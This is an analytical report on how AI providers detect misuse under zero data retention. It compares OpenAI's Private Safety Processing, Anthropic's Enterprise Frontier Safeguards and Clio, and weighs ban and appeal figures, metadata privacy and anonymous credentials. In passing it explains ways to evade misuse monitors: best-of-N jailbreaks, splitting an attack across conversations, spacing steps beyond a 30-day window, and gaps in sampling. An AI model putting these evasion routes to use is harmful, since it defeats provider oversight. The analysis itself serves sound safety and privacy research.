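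Published cases may also be biased in the other direction, making content look more important to discovery than it was. This is because a company that reveals exactly which payment pattern or login address exposed an operation helps the next operator avoid the same mistake, while quoting an operator's incriminating report to a superior gives away much less. Outsiders cannot measure the size of this bias.

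## Systems in which software reads the content and staff do not

In several cases that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, investigators learned an operation's purpose only by reading what its operators had written. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider promises customers that it will not keep such text. In 2026 the two companies took different positions on whether it was safe to make that promise for their most capable models. By September both had announced systems in which software searches stored conversations for misuse without staff seeing them.

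### The dispute over 30 days of text

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require that all prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 be stored for 30 days, including those of customers with zero data retention (ZDR). According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at the company can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when safety software flags it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

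*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, would not run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but still called it essential.

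OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data retention. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it said would let it look for misuse across conversations while still offering zero data retention. It promised a rollout and a technical white paper in September. On 20 August Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its retention rule, and on 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers hold the stored text themselves. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from businesses that found it hard to use the models with sensitive information.

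OpenAI's system seems to have got further since then. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation described two versions of PSP, referred customers to a set-up guide and cited an appendix of the white paper, so the promised paper had appeared. At about the same time, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still stated that EFS would arrive in phases from autumn 2026. Until it does, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ordinary ZDR for their own internal applications. AWS says this arrangement will end on 31 December 2026 for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock.

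### Where the text goes

Suppose a hospital uses an OpenAI model under ZDR with PSP. Its prompts and the model's answers go into storage that the hospital controls, where automated systems compare related interactions. If they find a risk, the hospital receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The hospital's staff investigate, and they can show OpenAI the text if they want to appeal.

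In the other version, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. It can impose this on a particular customer for a particular model after written notice. In its August preview, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to text it stored. Under a stricter measure, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep the text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI reserves this measure for cases where it considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

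EFS leaves more of the work to the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the text can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys and access rules. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities, or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so Anthropic's reviewers may still look at flagged text if the customer does not choose fully automated review.

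| Arrangement | Location of the text | Keys | What software can search later | Who receives flags | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, direct customers | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the customer if eligible | All text from the last 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | Not specified in the preview | Related interactions | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer |
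| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI | Customer, according to the preview | Flagged text and a sample of requests | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer; OpenAI staff only if the law requires it |
| Anthropic, EFS with all options | Customer's cloud account | Customer | A rolling window of traffic | Customer | Customer |
| Bedrock, most OpenAI models | AWS | Not specified | Flagged text, for up to 30 days | AWS | Not specified |
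| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS | Customer keys planned under EFS | All text, for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS staff |

Depending on which of Bedrock's two rules applies, AWS keeps either all text or only text that a classifier has flagged. It can later discover an attack in which every request looked harmless only if it keeps all the text. AWS does not share the stored text with OpenAI or Anthropic, so if an operator splits a job between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, AWS and Anthropic each hold only part of the text.

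EFS, unlike PSP, also has a gap when the customer is the offender. Anthropic's announcement describes flags that go to the customer and mentions none that go to Anthropic. This works well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key, but an offending customer receives the warnings about itself. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing its customers carefully, and it has worked on EFS mainly with large companies such as banks. But approved customers can also pass on requests from people Anthropic would not approve. The platform that helped life scientists evade Anthropic's regional ban, for example, had reached Claude through partners with ZDR.

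Even with customer-held keys, OpenAI's software can decrypt a customer's text until the customer withdraws permission. According to OpenAI's general guide to these keys, which may not match the design of PSP, OpenAI encrypts data with keys it generates and then encrypts those keys with the customer's master key. OpenAI then needs the customer's permission to decrypt the data.

Anthropic offers some customers a record of each time its staff view their text, with entries usually appearing within two business days. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* states that the record omits scans by software, so an empty record means only that no person at Anthropic has viewed the text. In rare cases, such as an investigation into severe harm, Anthropic can also preserve text outside the protection of the customer's encryption key, and the customer receives a notice when this happens.

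### Why a safety label is different from a token count

Under Pfefferkorn's definitions, all the arrangements in the table are content-dependent, because the provider's software has to read the text wherever it is stored.

The signal that OpenAI receives from PSP contains no text and is very small. If it had ten categories and four levels of severity, it could take only 40 values, which is less information than a short word usually carries. A label such as "biological weapons, high severity" would still reveal the subject of a conversation.

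The provider can also change what a label means. A token count always measures the same thing, but whoever writes the scanning software can make a label show the answer to any question about the text, such as whether a bank's lawyers have mentioned a certain merger. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle pick out one document from about a million. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic plans to do this, but a customer's privacy depends on who chooses the questions as well as on how much information the software reports.

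Labels can also be wrong because the classifier misclassifies the text, whereas ordinary metadata such as a token count is almost certainly correct. For example, a classifier may label a training exercise as an attempted cyberattack, and OpenAI's staff cannot open the text to check.

### Does serious misuse show only across conversations?

Both companies justify these systems by arguing that some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, quoted by Axios, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it. A student might ask either question, but together they could be steps in a break-in.

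Anthropic's main example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. If a filter had a 99.5% chance of stopping each variation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 500 would get through is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. Software that analysed all 500 attempts together could easily recognise them.

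These examples show that a detector needs a memory, but not all of them show that it needs to store text. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without storing something, and that the companies differ over how much raw content they need beyond the signals they keep. The table gives a judgement on how each kind of memory could help with the companies' own examples.

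| Pattern | What a history of metadata could show | What a history of text would add |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen key | A new network, new hours, a different model | The thief's purpose, and use too small to change the totals |
| Hundreds of variations of one request | A burst of requests of similar length | That they all ask for the same forbidden thing |
| Many accounts working on one job | Shared cards, networks and timing | What the job is |
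| Two related questions in separate conversations | Two short, ordinary conversations | The connection between them |

The risk of stolen keys is the weakest argument for storing text. Anthropic says the theft of customers' credentials is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, but under zero data retention (ZDR) a provider can still monitor which networks a key is used from and at what hours. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that requests from a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. Their wording often does, but the address they come from may look suspicious from the first request.

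Houze's example is a much better argument, because nothing in the metadata of two short conversations could show that one question builds on the other. If attacks like this are common among the most dangerous ones, a provider that relies on metadata alone will miss them however long it keeps its records.

As a compromise, a provider could have software read each request, update a risk score for the account and discard the text. This might catch repeated jailbreak attempts, since each one would raise the score. It would struggle with Houze's example, because each question deserves a low score. Investigators who learned of a new technique would also be unable to search past requests for it, as they could if the provider stored the text for 30 days.

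Partial storage has similar limits. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged text and a sample of other requests. If the sample were 10%, it would include both halves of an unflagged two-part attack only 1% of the time. An attack with 200 unflagged steps would leave about 20 of them in the sample, which might well be enough to detect it. Sampling therefore works better against long campaigns than short ones. A time limit works less well against long campaigns, because an attacker who waits 31 days between steps never has two of them in a 30-day window. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not disclosed how long the EFS window is.

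The companies word the argument carefully. OpenAI says the most serious risks are "not always visible" in one interaction, and Anthropic says that "some" attacks appear only across several. Stronger versions of the argument would be wrong, since a single blocked request started the investigation in Anthropic's own chikungunya case. Neither company has published the share of its serious cases that it could have found only by comparing conversations, which would show how much ZDR reduces safety.

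### What ZDR leaves in the record

ZDR leaves most metadata in place, and perhaps some derived signals. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can contain classifier outputs, and ZDR's terms exclude only customer content from those logs. OpenAI's separate "system data" also includes support requests and profiles of the people who use the service directly.

Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement covers prompts and responses. Anthropic may keep usage statistics if a customer turns on metrics logging in Claude Code. Profiles that developers create for their own end customers are outside ZDR too, and Anthropic keeps them until the developer deletes them. Companies can use an activity feed for audits, and Anthropic keeps that feed for six years.

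Neither company publishes a complete list of the metadata it keeps under ZDR, or says how long it keeps a separate record of each request. Monthly totals would be enough for billing but would not show that a key was being used at different hours than before. A provider that kept the time, network address, model and token counts of every request for 30 days could compare a customer's current and past behaviour without breaking a promise about content.

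### Commercial motives and missing numbers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a selling point, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had business reasons for their positions. OpenAI had an interest in arguing that customers could have both privacy and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers.

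Anthropic expected to lose business over its original rule, which makes the rule harder to explain by commercial motives and is some evidence that the company believed its safety argument. Its later behaviour is evidence against that. It called storage essential in August, but about three weeks later, before the replacement system was ready, it offered eligible customers ZDR on the same models, and it was still doing so in late November. It may have judged that vetted companies posed little risk, especially with its real-time classifiers still running. If so, it was relying partly on knowing who the customer was instead of on stored text.

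The announcements of PSP and EFS give no recall, false-positive rate or precision. Good figures may also be harder to produce under these systems than under the old one, in which the provider's staff review flagged text and learn which flags were wrong. Under EFS the customer learns this, and Anthropic finds out only if the customer reports back. Suppose 100 companies each receive three flags a month. No single company could learn much about the software's accuracy from three flags, but all 300 results together would give a fairly good estimate of its precision. Anthropic could ask customers to report only whether each flag was right or wrong, which would reveal very little about the text.

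Even that would not measure recall, because staff could not check the conversations the software had not flagged. Providers could instead plant simulated attacks in test accounts and count how many the software caught, although real attackers might behave differently.

### Clio: patterns without transcripts

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to study many conversations without having staff read them. An AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts the summaries into numerical representations of their meaning and groups similar ones. Another model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for personal information. Analysts see, for example, "help with job applications" and the size of that group.

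The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 made-up conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result for learning what people use a model for, but it doesn't measure how well Clio detects misuse. If one conversation in 10,000 were malicious, putting every malicious conversation in the wrong group would lower Clio's accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

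Clio has helped find misuse that was visible only across accounts. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Clio discards small groups of conversations, which limits what else it can find. If only one person asked about a nerve agent, Clio would either discard the conversation with its small group or place it in a larger group about chemistry. Anthropic said it did not use Clio's results to punish accounts automatically, which seems sensible because Clio is designed to describe large groups of users.

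Clio is content-dependent, like PSP and EFS, because a model reads every conversation it summarises. It shows analysts more than a category and severity, and can reveal kinds of misuse that nobody had thought to look for. The newer systems, as the companies describe them, look for risks that the provider has already defined.

### Hardware that hides data from its operator

Customers of PSP and EFS have to trust that the scanning software sends out only what the provider promises. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, written in early September, found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Gogia also considers verification the hard part, since security companies have long worked with derived signals.

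Confidential computing could replace some of that trust with proof. It uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory, so even the people running the machine cannot normally read it. When a program starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the customer or an auditor has inspected. It releases the key that decrypts the text only if the hashes match. This check is called remote attestation.

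With this hardware, a provider could still run a full content classifier over every prompt and prove to the customer that the program can send out only a category and a severity. WhatsApp uses the technique for AI features such as message summaries, so that its servers can process messages that its staff cannot read. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, but OpenAI's August preview of PSP mentioned neither technique.

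Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is acceptable. Providers update their classifiers often as attackers change tactics, and every update produces a new hash. Defences will lag behind attacks if customers must inspect each version first, but the proof is less useful if they accept new versions automatically. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, together with appeals and incident handling.

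The hardware can also fail. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from protected processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most criminals don't have but the data centre's operator does.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

Cryptographic inference goes further, because the provider's machines never hold the readable text. In a simplified example, a customer wants a server to add 7 and 5 without learning either number. The customer adds a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second. The server receives 107 and 205 and returns 312, and the customer subtracts 300 to get 12. Homomorphic encryption does this securely for both addition and multiplication, which is enough to approximate everything a language model computes. A related method, secure multi-party computation, splits the prompt into random-looking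 pieces and gives them to separate computers whose owners must not combine them.

The main obstacle is speed. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B, a small language model, by the second method. It took about five minutes per token, so a 100-token answer would have taken more than eight hours. Later methods are considerably faster but still far slower than ordinary inference, especially for the largest models.

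A provider that served a model this way could not scan prompts or outputs, and it would have no refusals to count. It could add a safety classifier to the encrypted computation and have the protocol reveal only the verdict, but that would take more computation, and the provider would again have a signal derived from the content. It could still decide who gets an account, check identities, limit requests and charge for them. It could also link accounts through payments and timing, unless it used anonymous credentials, which let customers prove that they have paid without identifying themselves.

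A model that has learned to refuse questions about nerve agents will still refuse them under encryption, since the same calculations produce the answer. But the provider would not see the refusal. If the user then made 499 attempts to get round it, the provider would see only the number of requests and perhaps their length. It could limit each customer to 50 requests a day, which would spread those attempts over ten days but also restrict every honest customer. A provider might reasonably decide not to offer encrypted inference at all for its most dangerous models.

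## Errors, appeals and privacy: what detection from metadata costs users

A provider that bans accounts will sometimes ban an honest customer, and Anthropic publishes the fullest figures on how often customers object. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million that the January edition of the same page gives for the previous six months. Earlier figures are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

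| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

Anthropic doesn't explain the 2026 jump in reported bans. Relays and account farms may be responsible for much of it, since one operator can lose thousands of accounts at once. The company may also have started counting more kinds of ban. In August 2025 it described bans only as enforcement of its Usage Policy, while the 2026 pages add its terms of service and regional restrictions.

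OpenAI is harder to compare. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate moderation data for the EU, but according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, these data count warnings as suspensions, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions.

### Why 42,000 reversals don't give an error rate

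In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 11% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.4% of all bans. Neither figure is the false-positive rate (the share of honest accounts that lose access), which can't be calculated because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of honest accounts or the number of wrongful bans.

The 42,000 reversals are compatible with very different error rates. If only 42,000 bans were wrong and every affected customer appealed and won, then 99.6% of the bans were right. If 570,000 were wrong (5% of the total), then only about one in fourteen affected customers appealed and won. With 100 million honest accounts, a figure chosen only for illustration, the false-positive rate would be 0.04% in the first case and 0.57% in the second.

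Many honest people probably don't appeal, because opening a new account or switching to a competitor is quicker. People who know they broke the rules presumably appeal even less often, so the 11% may overstate the share of all bans that were wrong. Reviewers can also uphold a wrongful ban or overturn a justified one.

The figures also mix bans with different causes. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the Usage Policy, account creation from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service as reasons for a ban. Location bans probably rest on metadata. Usage Policy bans probably rest mostly on content, since Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes enforcement by classifiers that are Claude models. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million bans had each cause, or how often appeals succeeded for each.

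### Who is likely to be flagged by mistake

VPN users have the best-documented problem. A VPN sends many customers' traffic through the same few addresses, so a limit on requests per address can block all of them because of one abuser. Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) describes this as routine on websites, and Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) acknowledges that VPN users are more likely to be blocked. Cloudflare sells tools that do such blocking, so it is in a position to know. Neither paper gives a rate of blocking, and both describe websites in general rather than AI services in particular.

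For other groups the evidence is thinner:

| Who | What may look suspicious | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People on campus, office or mobile networks | Many accounts behind one address | Plausible for the same reason as with VPNs, but unmeasured |
| Travellers | A new country and new hours | Plausible, but unmeasured |
| Security researchers | Long bursts of activity, attack tools | Garland's bound makes errors unavoidable if their metadata nearly matches attackers'; nobody has published how closely it does |
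| Developers who run large jobs on several keys | High volume and matching hours | In Khilar's timing experiments, a simulated honest company looked exactly like a campaign |

Customer complaints add examples of possible errors, but don't show how often errors occur. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a customer whose work involves agriculture says their whole organisation lost access. The administrators couldn't check usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses too. The customer wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites had caused the ban. The story is unverified, and the cause could as easily have been a payment or a network address.

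### Appealing against a pattern

A ban based on a pattern of activity is much harder to appeal than one based on a particular prompt. Someone banned over a prompt can explain it, perhaps by showing that a question about poison was for a detective novel. But suppose a provider bans a translation agency because its eight accounts share two payment cards and are active from 1 to 4 a.m. If the notice mentions only "suspicious activity", the agency won't know that it should explain its overnight batch job. If the notice lists every sign, a reseller who receives the same notice learns what to change to avoid detection.

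The provider could reasonably name the type of evidence but keep the thresholds secret. If it said "Your accounts share payment details", the agency would know what to explain, and resellers would learn little, because they must already assume that providers compare cards.

Human review alone doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 states that people who lost their accounts could generally appeal and that a person reviewed each appeal. But a reviewer who sees only the same metadata may repeat the mistake, and zero data retention (ZDR) leaves no stored text that could clear the customer.

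In EU social media disputes, a platform that can't or won't produce the evidence can lose by default. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that rules on disputes about Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and three other services (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In its first 1,500 or so rulings, it overturned more than three quarters of the platforms' decisions, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. About two thirds of those reversals were defaults, made because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed content. So users won about half of all cases by default, and the cases decided after a review split about evenly between users and platforms.

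If the same default rule applied to an AI provider that had promised to keep no content, every ban that a customer challenged would be overturned, including bans on real offenders. An independent reviewer could instead examine the provider's metadata and detection method in confidence, so that the provider would have to justify the ban but not publish the method.

### Can the customer supply the missing text?

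A customer who kept copies of the conversations can volunteer them. This works fairly well for one person with a few dozen exchanges. The provider can compare the times and lengths of the exchanges with its billing records and see whether any are missing. It can't easily tell whether the customer rewrote them, because text of the right length is easy to invent. The provider could address this by signing a hash of each exchange, returning the signature to the customer and keeping nothing. The customer could later use the signature to prove that a text was genuine.

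The reply is much weaker for a developer whose own customers caused the flag. Suppose a letter-writing app has 3,000 users, and one of them starts producing hundreds of extortion letters a night. The provider sees a burst of traffic on the developer's key and suspends the key. The developer may have promised users not to keep their letters. If it did keep them, it would need users' permission to share them, and the extortionist is unlikely to agree. If the developer shares all the letters anyway, they will prove that the misuse happened.

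The developer needs to show who was responsible. Separate identifiers for each user would help, as would evidence that the developer has removed the extortionist. A provider that accepts only the text as a defence would miss this evidence.

Asking flagged customers for their conversations also weakens the privacy case for using metadata. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the screen wrongly flags 9,999 customers. If each had to submit private conversations to recover an account, staff would read a great deal of innocent text, which the system was meant to avoid.

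### What 800 phone logs revealed

In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016) used phone records to test the common assumption that metadata is less private than content. Stanford News reported in *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) that more than 800 volunteers installed an app that collected the numbers, times and lengths of their past calls and texts. The app collected records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, but no recordings or messages.

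The researchers first had to match the phone numbers to names. *MetaPhone*, an earlier account that Mutchler co-authored in 2014, reports that two public business directories were enough to identify 18% of the 33,688 numbers that 546 participants had contacted. With more searching, the final study matched 82% of a sample of numbers to an identity, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016).

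Many of the names were revealing. In the 2014 data, 57% of participants had at least one call with a health service, 10% with a legal service and 2% with an adult establishment. The researchers also guessed each person's religion from the religious organisation they called most, and compared the guess with the person's Facebook profile. They were right for 11 of 15 people, a sample too small to support a precise accuracy figure. *MetaPhone* also doesn't report how often guessing the most common religion for everyone would have been right.

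Combinations of calls revealed more. One participant had spoken to cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy and called a reporting line for a heart monitor. The researchers inferred that this participant had an irregular heartbeat and confirmed it from public sources. They also confirmed that another participant, who had called a rifle dealer and a manufacturer's support line, owned a firearm. A third had a long early-morning call with her sister, then called a Planned Parenthood clinic two days later and again over the following weeks. The researchers chose not to contact her, so any inference from those calls is unconfirmed.

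US rules at the time let the National Security Agency examine anyone within two calls of a suspect. The study also estimated that, for one starting phone, this would cover roughly 25,000 people. The researchers acknowledged, in a passage that Boing Boing (2016) quotes, that their dataset was small and unrepresentative. This makes the percentages less reliable but affects the basic finding less, since a few confirmed cases are enough to show that such inferences are possible.

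### What AI usage records could reveal

An AI usage record lacks the most revealing part of a phone log, the number dialled, because every request goes to the same company. For someone who uses one chatbot directly, the metadata should therefore reveal less than phone records of the same length. Nobody seems to have repeated the telephone study with AI logs.

A long record would still reveal a good deal. Times of use show roughly when someone sleeps, and a change in them could follow a new baby, an illness or night shifts. IP addresses can show a move, a trip abroad or the week when requests stopped coming from an employer's network. A law firm's token use might triple shortly before a merger. The experiments on traffic showed that a person's mix of AI tools also gives some indication of their occupation.

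Safety identifiers can show which apps a person uses, much as phone records show which numbers they dialled. If a debt-advice app and a therapy app create OpenAI's safety identifiers by hashing the same email address in the same way, they will send OpenAI the same identifier. OpenAI could then tell that one person uses both apps without reading any content. There is no sign that OpenAI makes such links, and developers could prevent them by adding their own secret to the address before hashing it.

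Metadata also makes stored content more sensitive. In Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Ken Liu, a co-creator of the Open Anonymity Project, gives the example of asking how to get antidepressants in Palo Alto. Many people might ask that question, but it becomes private when the provider knows who asked it. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference (2025)* treats even the fact that a person made a query as something to protect.

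### Months of metadata or seconds of content?

Suppose a customer sends 40 requests a day. After six months, a provider that keeps linked metadata has about 7,300 log entries, each recording a time, address, model and length. A second provider lets software read each request, then discards the text and the log and keeps only an occasional label. A thief or police officer who gained access at that point would learn far more from the first provider.

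The second provider's software has still processed every word, including diagnoses and passwords, and the provider could change what it looks for. It couldn't run the new search on text it had already deleted, though, while a provider that keeps metadata can use it later to answer questions nobody had thought of when it was collected.

Customers who mainly fear leaks and later legal demands are therefore better off with brief scanning. Those who distrust the provider, or fear that a government could make it change the software, have more reason to prefer detection from metadata. Most customers can't choose, since even under ZDR OpenAI and Anthropic can both scan content and analyse metadata.

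How long the provider keeps metadata greatly affects both users' privacy and what the provider can detect. The telephone researchers based their inferences on roughly six months of records. Thirty days of AI logs would reveal less about a person's life and should be enough to notice many stolen keys, but the provider would miss some patterns that develop slowly. It could also make older entries less precise, for example by replacing an address with a country and an exact time with a date.

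### How the law treats the two kinds of data

US law protects content from the government more than it protects metadata. According to the telephone study, an officer could get calling records with a subpoena, essentially a formal letter from the investigating agency, while demands for content had to meet much stricter requirements. The US Supreme Court gave some metadata more protection in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires a warrant for records of a phone's location over a long period. Courts have not settled how far that reasoning extends to an AI provider's address logs.

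AI companies apply the same division. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* separates non-content requests, which seek names, email addresses, payment details and transaction histories through legal process such as subpoenas, from content requests, which rely on process such as search warrants. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 224 non-content requests and disclosed data on 307 accounts. It received 75 content requests and disclosed data on 84 accounts. In the first half of 2026, non-content requests rose to 620 and content requests to 146, a ratio of about four to one.

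EU data-protection law distinguishes less sharply between content and metadata. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which includes both prompts and usage logs tied to a person's account, and it expressly mentions online identifiers and location data. A provider needs a lawful basis for using either prompts or logs, and may not keep them in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Information that reveals health, religion or sexual orientation gets extra protection, which will apply to prompts more often than to token counts. The EU's ePrivacy rules also restrict the use of traffic data, but lawmakers wrote them for services that carry communications, and an AI model is not obviously such a service.

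A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives users of online platforms a right to challenge suspensions. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, though most of these presumably concerned posts rather than suspensions. The law covers AI services only in part. Anthropic considers parts of its Claude.ai chat service to be covered, and OpenAI's 2025 report includes ChatGPT but doesn't list OpenAI's API. A developer who loses an API key may therefore have to rely on the contract. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, which brings stricter duties by January 2027.

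### Anonymous credentials, step by step

Cryptography can reduce how much linked metadata a provider collects in the first place. An anonymous credential lets a customer prove a right to make a request without revealing which account holds that right. The simplest version uses blind signatures, in which the provider signs a number it can't see. Here is a toy example in which every result is the remainder after division by 55:

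1. The customer logs in and pays as usual. The provider checks the account and allows it 100 tokens for the day.
2. For each token, the customer's device picks a random number, say 13, and a second number, say 2, to disguise it. It raises 2 to a public power, 3, and multiplies the result by 13. That makes 104, which leaves a remainder of 49. The device sends 49.
3. The provider signs by raising 49 to its secret power, 27, which leaves 14. It returns 14 and deducts one token from the account's allowance.
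4. The device removes the disguise by dividing 14 by 2. It now has the number 13 and a valid signature for it, 7.
5. Later, the device sends a prompt together with 13 and 7, over a connection that hides its address. The provider checks that 7 raised to the public power leaves 13 (343 does), and that nobody has used 13 before. It then answers the prompt.

The provider saw 49 and 14 when it issued the token, and sees 13 and 7 when the customer spends it. Because it doesn't know the disguise, it can't match the two events. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so customers can't forge signatures.

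Newer designs replace many tokens with one credential that contains a hidden balance. The customer proves that the balance is high enough with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider then issues a new credential with a lower balance, which it can't read either. The IRTF's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2025), a draft specification, lists API credits as one use. In Cloudflare's tests, checking and renewing such a credential took the server under 2 milliseconds and added about 2 kilobytes of traffic, which is negligible compared with the resources needed to run a large model.

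### Limits without links

Anonymous credentials preserve rate limits. If 24,000 accounts can each obtain 100 tokens a day, they can send at most 2.4 million requests a day, the same as with ordinary accounts. The provider can still look for shared payment cards or bulk registrations when customers sign up.

Detection from metadata can't link accounts through their later behaviour when anonymous authentication hides which account sent each request. Three hundred accounts that start and stop together would add to total traffic without appearing as a group. A stolen credential used at new hours from a new country wouldn't stand out either. *Anonymous Bot Authentication (2026)*, a draft internet standard, acknowledges this limit and rules out lists of banned users, because controls that depend on an abuser's identity can't work with anonymous authentication.

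Credentials with a hidden balance recover a little of this. Cloudflare suggests deducting more credits for suspicious requests, or refusing to renew a credential after a clear attack. If a customer starts with 100 credits and each blocked jailbreak attempt deducts 20, the fifth attempt exhausts the credential. The provider never learns who made the attempts, but it needs a classifier that reads content to recognise them.

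Some of these systems already exist. Mozilla notes that Apple uses blind tokens to authenticate users of Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests, without linking their activity to their identity. The Open Anonymity Project's chat product is meant to stop AI providers from linking queries to one another or to a person. Other work is at an earlier stage. *STAR (2026)* proposes an anonymous rate limiter built on protected processors, and mentions AI requests about personal health as a use. Mozilla's own design would let a subscription or phone number count as proof that a visitor isn't one of thousands of fake ones. The design is for websites in general, including those that AI agents visit.

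In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a way for customers to use paid AI services anonymously. A customer might deposit $100 in digital currency and make 500 requests, each with its own ticket. Each ticket corresponds to a line, y = k + a·x, where k is the customer's secret key, a is fixed by the ticket and x depends on the prompt. One request reveals one point on the line, which is compatible with any key. If the customer uses the same ticket for two different prompts, the two points reveal the key, and anyone can then claim the deposit.

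The customer also puts up a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if a prompt breaks its rules. The provider can't keep this money, so it doesn't profit from false accusations. However, an anonymous customer who wanted to appeal might have to identify themselves.

Metadata can also undermine users' anonymity. In a reply to the proposal, an engineer who used to work at Hugging Face argued that output lengths and response times could let a provider link a user's requests to each other again. They suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, which would hide the differences but cost roughly 20–40% more because customers would pay for tokens they didn't use.

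The prompts themselves may be an even bigger weakness. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, removed names, addresses and account data from real conversations, then used software to match them to earlier conversations by known users. The software correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of known coding users, a group of only about 30, and for up to about 10% of known users of a general chatbot. Rewriting the prompts with tools that hide personal style made little difference. A provider could try to rebuild account links this way, but it would have to analyse the text and would make many mistakes. At these settings, the software wrongly matched up to 10% of people with no earlier record to someone else's account.
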